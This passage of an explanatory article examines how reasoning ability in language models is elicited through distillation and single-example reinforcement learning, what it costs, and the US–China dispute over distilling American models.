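Copying a reasoning model's mannerisms isn't enough. A student trained on traces with 67% of the steps deleted used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was lower. Ordinary distillation also visibly changes the use of these words. In the experiments on small students, Li and colleagues found that long traces mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens such as "wait", "But" and "Let". LIMO's selection formula gives higher scores to traces with similar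 wording, and presumably works because the wording tends to accompany real checking.

Another clue is that little of the model has to change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers freeze the original weights and train small added matrices. Using 7,000 traces, Li, Cao and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as updating the whole model. LoRA scored 86.6% against 87.8% on MATH-500, and 40.0% against 33.3% on AIME 2024, where the gap was two questions. Earlier studies had found LoRA much worse than full fine-tuning when a task required new knowledge, so its success here fits the idea that the student is mostly learning how to approach problems.

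### Reinforcement learning on one example

RL on a single question gives the most extreme evidence for elicitation. It isn't distillation, but because there is no teacher, the improvement has to come almost entirely from what the model can already produce.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question. With the best question, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 questions. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

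The most closely studied question asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before any training, the model already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in another 6%, so the question can hardly have taught it much mathematics. Many other questions also each raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points.

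The model still needed a lot of training with only one example. It made 1,024 attempts at the sail question in every step, and its MATH-500 score peaked after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. The researchers chose which checkpoints to report by their test scores, which inflates the results somewhat.

Much of the gain on MATH-500 came from answer format. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses, and it often repeated itself at the end. Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the checking program could read, whether or not it was correct, and this alone raised the score to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail question raised it to 72.8%, so format can account for about 80% of the gain on that test. On the harder AIME 2024, the score rose from 6.7% to 8.8% with the format reward and to 15.4% with the correctness reward. Format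 can therefore account for about a quarter of the gain there.

Some of the improvement requires no training. When the researchers put the sail question in the prompt, along with a solution the model had written itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. RL on the same question took it to 79.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from RL. Its six-test average rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with the sail question, and only to 19.8% with all 1,209 questions. This again suggests that the gains depend on the starting model, so results from Qwen may not generalize.

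A follow-up extended the method beyond mathematics. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, had strong models write questions combining several sciences, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B on one of them. It asks how many photons of a given wavelength are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. These are the average scores across subjects from mathematics to engineering:

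| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 6.4 |
| One example shown in the prompt (best result) | 19.4 |
| RL on MATH, thousands of questions | 19.5 |
| RL on 1,389 selected MATH questions | 25.0 |
| RL on one existing mathematics question (best result) | 29.2 |
| RL on the DNA question | 30.8 |

In mathematics, training on the DNA question was barely better than training on the 1,389 selected questions, at 38.3% against 38.0%. Its advantage was in other subjects, for which the larger, mathematics-only sets were a poor match. The model's starting scores also look too low to reflect what it knew. Before training, it scored 5.1% in biology, where the questions are multiple choice and guessing should earn about 10% or more. Part of the gain probably came from just learning to answer in the expected form, as in the earlier experiment.

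### What repeated attempts show

If training only draws out existing abilities, the starting model should occasionally solve the same problems without it. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are correct, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 32 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 2/32, or 6%, but pass@16 is 1 − (16 × 15)/(32 × 31), or 76%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can still have a good chance of solving the question within 16.

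*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used this measure to compare RL-trained models with their starting models. RL on a set of competition problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on separate test problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, but its pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. With three times as many training steps, pass@1 reached 28.3% and pass@256 fell to 63.9%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it no longer solved some problems that the starting model could solve within 256 attempts.

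On AIME 2024, a 7B model trained with RL solved 19 of the 30 questions at least once. Its starting model had solved those 19 and four more, for a total of 77%, which is higher than the 72.6% that DeepSeek's 32B student scores on single attempts. So even a fairly small model without reasoning training already has a lot of ability for elicitation to draw out.

Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check, the researchers removed questions that the model could sometimes guess without any working, and read its solutions to the hardest of the rest. They found sound reasoning for five of the six questions they could judge.

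By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B student stayed clearly ahead of its starting model throughout the tested range, and the paper concludes that the teacher had supplied new reasoning patterns. That is probably at least partly right, but the two models had the same number of attempts without having the same token limit. The starting model was limited to 4,096 tokens, too few for a long trace even if it was able to write one.

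Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, offer another explanation, that distillation raises pass@k at large k only when the traces contain new knowledge. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B try each of the 7,500 MATH training questions 256 times and dropped those it never solved. They then trained it on up to four correct QwQ-32B traces for each remaining question. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its starting model overtook it given enough attempts. DeepSeek's 1.5B student kept its lead on AIME 2025, where its pass@256 was 70.0% (21 questions) and the starting model's was 56.7% (17 questions). Doubling the starting model's attempts to 512 did not improve its result.

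This shows that long traces do not automatically expand what a student can solve, but it doesn't isolate new knowledge as the cause. The starting model had solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once, so the filter removed only about 210 of them, and Kim and colleagues in effect distilled on nearly all of a fairly easy question set. DeepSeek also used far more data, which covered more subjects and came from a different teacher. A better control would be a student trained on the same number of traces for questions the starting model couldn't solve.

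It is also unclear how the result applies to s1 and LIMO. Their training questions were much harder, so by Kim and colleagues' reasoning, their traces could have added knowledge. But a model that fails a hard question once may still be able to solve it, as the pass@16 example shows. A direct test would give both s1 and its starting model hundreds of attempts at a new set of hard questions.

Kim and colleagues also found evidence that RL does more than make a model repeat its existing good answers more often. Training the 1.5B model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct solutions from its RL-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, about as high as RL itself. The RL-trained model's solutions were evidently better training data, even though they were no longer than the original model's and contained fewer words such as "wait".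 RL can apparently improve how a model solves problems without increasing the number it can solve.

As of 2026, the evidence still suggests that ordinary RL on small models does little for pass@k at large k, but that a little help from a teacher can change this. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) target questions that GRPO can't learn from because every attempt fails. They sampled each model 256 times per question to find problems at the edge of its ability. A teacher then wrote traces for 20 of these problems. The model had solved half of the 20 only after more than 32 attempts and had never solved the other half. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the traces, ran RL on a wider range of problems, and repeated the process for three rounds.

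Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The comparison does not separate the effect of the traces from the effect of the choice of RL problems, so the teacher may account for only part of the gain. It also does not rule out that RL can extend a model's abilities without a teacher, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL runs did so.

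## What reasoning distillation costs and how far it spreads capability

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of reasoning traces costs very little. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. Training the same starting model on all 59,000 examples in their pool took 394 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, roughly what the rental company Lambda charged in early 2025, training would cost about $20 on the small set and $1,200 on the full pool. The saving of a little over $1,000 matters to a university group that wants to try dozens of training sets, but hardly at all to a company.

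Even with 800,000 examples, training DeepSeek's 32B student would have cost just under $20,000 (about 6,300 H100-hours), assuming that cost is proportional to the number of tokens and that the student made as many passes over its data as s1 did. So the number of examples has little effect on who can afford to distill a model. Access to good traces and a strong starting model matters much more.

### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

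In January 2025, NovaSky, a team at UC Berkeley, announced *Sky-T1*, a reasoning model that cost less than $450 to train. To create the training data, the team used QwQ-32B-Preview to solve mathematics, coding, science and puzzle questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the traces in a uniform format. The team then discarded mathematics solutions that did not match the known answer and programs that failed their tests, which left about 17,000 examples. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 chip-hours.

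The rewriting step was mainly meant to help the checking program find the answers. On one set of coding problems, QwQ appeared to be right only about 25% of the time when the program looked for code at the end of each response, and more than 90% of the time after the rewriting.

Within days of R1's release, Bespoke Labs repeated the recipe with R1 as the teacher. *Bespoke-Stratos* skipped the rewriting because R1's traces were already tidy. Using GPT-4o-mini to judge the mathematics answers raised the share of correct solutions that survived the filter from 25% to 73%. Generating the traces took an hour and a half and cost $800, more than NovaSky spent on its whole training run.

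The change of teacher coincided with a large improvement on AIME 2024, from 43.3% for Sky-T1 to 63.3% for Bespoke's 32B model. That was one question behind the 66.7% that Bespoke Labs measured for DeepSeek's 32B student, which had 47 times as many examples. The gap was wider on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, where Bespoke's model scored 26.2% and DeepSeek's 38.2%. Bespoke's AIME score may also be a little lucky, since Li, Cao and colleagues, from the Sky-T1 team, trained the same starting model on the same 17,000 traces and got 56.7%.

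### Costs outside the training run

The price of a training run doesn't include making and choosing the examples. The s1 project generated traces for all 59,000 questions, and ran and graded the attempts used to filter them by difficulty, so selecting fewer examples lowered only the cost of training. At Bespoke's prices, the traces alone would have cost between $2,000 and $3,000, over a hundred times as much as training s1.

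LIMO's filter probably cost much more, since it started with tens of millions of problems. The 50,000-example set that Kim, Cho and Han built in 2026 also seems more expensive than its size suggests. Two teachers each wrote a trace and revised it twice, which makes six traces per question, or about 300,000 in all if every question went through the full process. Kim, Cho and Han compare their set with larger ones of 220,000 to 800,000 examples. Their method moves much of the expense from training the student to preparing its data.

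Training the teacher costs far more than distilling from it. The dollar figures in the table assume $3 per H100-hour for s1 and $2 per H800-hour for DeepSeek. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training s1 on 1,000 examples | 7 | about $20 |
| Training on s1's full pool of 59,000 | 394 | about $1,200 |
| Training Sky-T1 on 17,000 | 152 | about $450 |
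| Generating Bespoke's 17,000 traces | | $800 |
| Creating DeepSeek's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The three R1 figures come from *DeepSeek-R1* and add up to $294,000, excluding the company's preparatory experiments on a smaller model. The V3 figure is DeepSeek's own, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog, and it fits the technical details. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* calculates that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 180,000 per trillion tokens. But the V3 figure is the rental price of one successful run. Outside estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

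Distilling a reasoning model is clearly much cheaper than training the original. Even DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800,000 examples, probably cost under $30,000 for data and training, compared with nearly $6 million for V3 and R1 combined.

Most of that saving, though, came from Alibaba's release of Qwen2.5 for anyone to download, which spared the s1 and Sky-T1 teams an expense in the millions. Distillation then spared them the RL stage and the expertise it requires. Turning V3 into R1 cost only about 5% as much as training V3, so a company that already had a model as good as V3 could perhaps have afforded the RL itself, if it knew how.

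### Whether cheap copies can keep up with the frontier

These low prices raise the worry that when a leading laboratory releases a better model, its rivals could collect a few of its traces, fine-tune an open model on them, and have something nearly as good within weeks. The rivals would need readable traces from the new model, a starting model that already has most of the underlying ability, and tasks similar to those in the examples.

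Access to traces depends on the developer. DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of R1 and QwQ, so anyone can run them and read their full traces. The s1 team was able to collect traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through Google's API. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and showed users summaries, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Hiding traces does not prevent distillation altogether. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. But final answers are a poor substitute for full reasoning, and the OpenThoughts student did far worse when its training traces had no self-reflection. In TechRadar's *Chinese military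 reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow who studied Chinese military papers on distillation, similarly argues that teaching a student the reasoning is much harder than getting the right output from it, which is comparatively easy.

Hiding reasoning traces also protects only a developer's lead over the best open teacher. Once R1 was released, hiding o1's traces could no longer stop anyone from training a student to o1-preview's level in mathematics. By the time Scientific American published *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, users had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times.

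Strong starting models are easy to get, but they come from a few companies. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, existing Qwen models would remain available but gradually fall further behind. A student's gains depend heavily on its starting model, so reasoning traces from frontier models would not make up for a weak one. NovaSky saw only modest gains from its method with 7B and 14B models.

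The biggest obstacle to spreading capability is that the training examples must resemble the target tasks. Bespoke's 32B model beat o1-preview by 23 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 17 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Training on one skill can also weaken another. NovaSky's student model scored 43.3% on AIME after training on its first 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics examples, fell to 36.7% with the addition of coding examples, and returned to 43.3% with harder problems of both kinds. Each change amounts to only two questions, so the interference may be partly noise.

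Agent work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a longer job, is even further from contest mathematics. An AIME question has one short answer, and the model needs only the question to work it out. An agent has to act, read the result, and recover when something unexpected happens, so its training examples must include those results as well as the model's reasoning. Developers do distill parts of this work. The Reuters investigation describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems. They used these plans to help train a smaller model to organize such tasks. Planning is only one part of the job, however, and the s1 and LIMO results don't show how many examples the rest would take.

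### The dispute over distilling US models

American laboratories say that Chinese companies have been distilling their models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the February figure by company.

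| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning traces |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent reasoning, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agent coding, coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million, from April 22 to June 5, 2026 | |

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also issued a public advisory, naming those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they allege that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also argue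 that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data it obtained this way. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

Chinese officials have defended distillation by arguing that their companies did not need it and that everyone does it. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to threats of sanctions in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said that the accusations lacked evidence, that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones and some already lead the world, and that many US companies distill Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu the same month,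 Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The short interval between releases is weak evidence of independent work, because fine-tuning on traces takes only hours or days. A Chinese model that leads on some task is better evidence. The ministry is also right that distillation is common on both sides. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, and Sequoia reports that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers. The main difference is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, whereas the Chinese models in question are openly available.

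The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's published experiments support the second view, at least for early 2025. R1-Zero learned to reason through RL, with no traces to imitate, although V3's pretraining text contained some answers from OpenAI's models. There is much less evidence about the models of 2026. The volume of exchanges shows how much effort companies allegedly put into distillation, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of the same model, trained with and without the American outputs.

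The advisory suggests that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. As The Next Web points out, customers wrongly suspected of distilling would unknowingly get worse answers. The alterations might also do little to hinder a student model, since students can learn a good deal even from traces with wrong answers, and alterations large enough to spoil the training might no longer be subtle.

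### Why anyone would collect millions of exchanges

The 1,000 examples of s1 brought a 32B model to about the level of o1-preview on contest mathematics. A company trying to compete with the best models of 2026 across coding, tool use and other tasks could still benefit from 28.8 million exchanges, because its target is much harder and its starting model probably reasons at length already. Larger datasets also kept helping in the OpenThoughts experiments, up to more than a million examples.

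The figures in the table fit this explanation fairly well. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges, the only ones aimed mainly at reasoning traces, are about equal in number to the examples in a large public reasoning dataset. The exchanges that numbered in the millions were for agent work and coding.

A single training example may also contain many exchanges. An agent may need dozens to finish one job, because the model needs the result of each command before it can choose the next. At 50 exchanges per job, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 260,000 jobs. Developers also discard much of what they collect; s1's team kept one trace in 59. The agencies allege that MiniMax was gathering data for RL too, which would not go into a set of traces. None of this proves that the companies needed so many exchanges. They may have collected as much as they could, since each exchange is cheap compared with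 pretraining.

### The remaining lag and the effect on chip controls

Rivals have trailed frontier models by months, rather than the weeks it would take if a few traces were enough to copy one. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had been seven months behind the US frontier on average since 2023. That average covers more than a year before the first reasoning models, so it is only a rough guide to how fast reasoning spreads. Still, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, remained some months behind in late 2026. Much of the delay presumably comes from pretraining and RL, which take longer than distillation.

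Seven months also gives a laboratory little time to recover the cost of a new model. An article in Just Security argues that large-scale distillation undermines the economics of American AI, because the companies doing it avoid the computing, engineering and safety costs of the original. Even a somewhat weaker model can take customers away if it is much cheaper.

Distillation may also weaken US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington said in November 2026 it would tighten further. TechRadar argues that distillation gets around them because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. Fine-tuning can indeed take only a few hundred chip-hours, but someone must still pretrain each new starting model, and V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. Serving a distilled model to millions of users would also take a great many chips, because reasoning models write so much per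 question. At its best AIME 2024 score, s1 wrote about 7,300 tokens of reasoning for each one. The restrictions are therefore least effective against small, specialized models, and more effective against companies that want to pretrain new models or serve large numbers of users.
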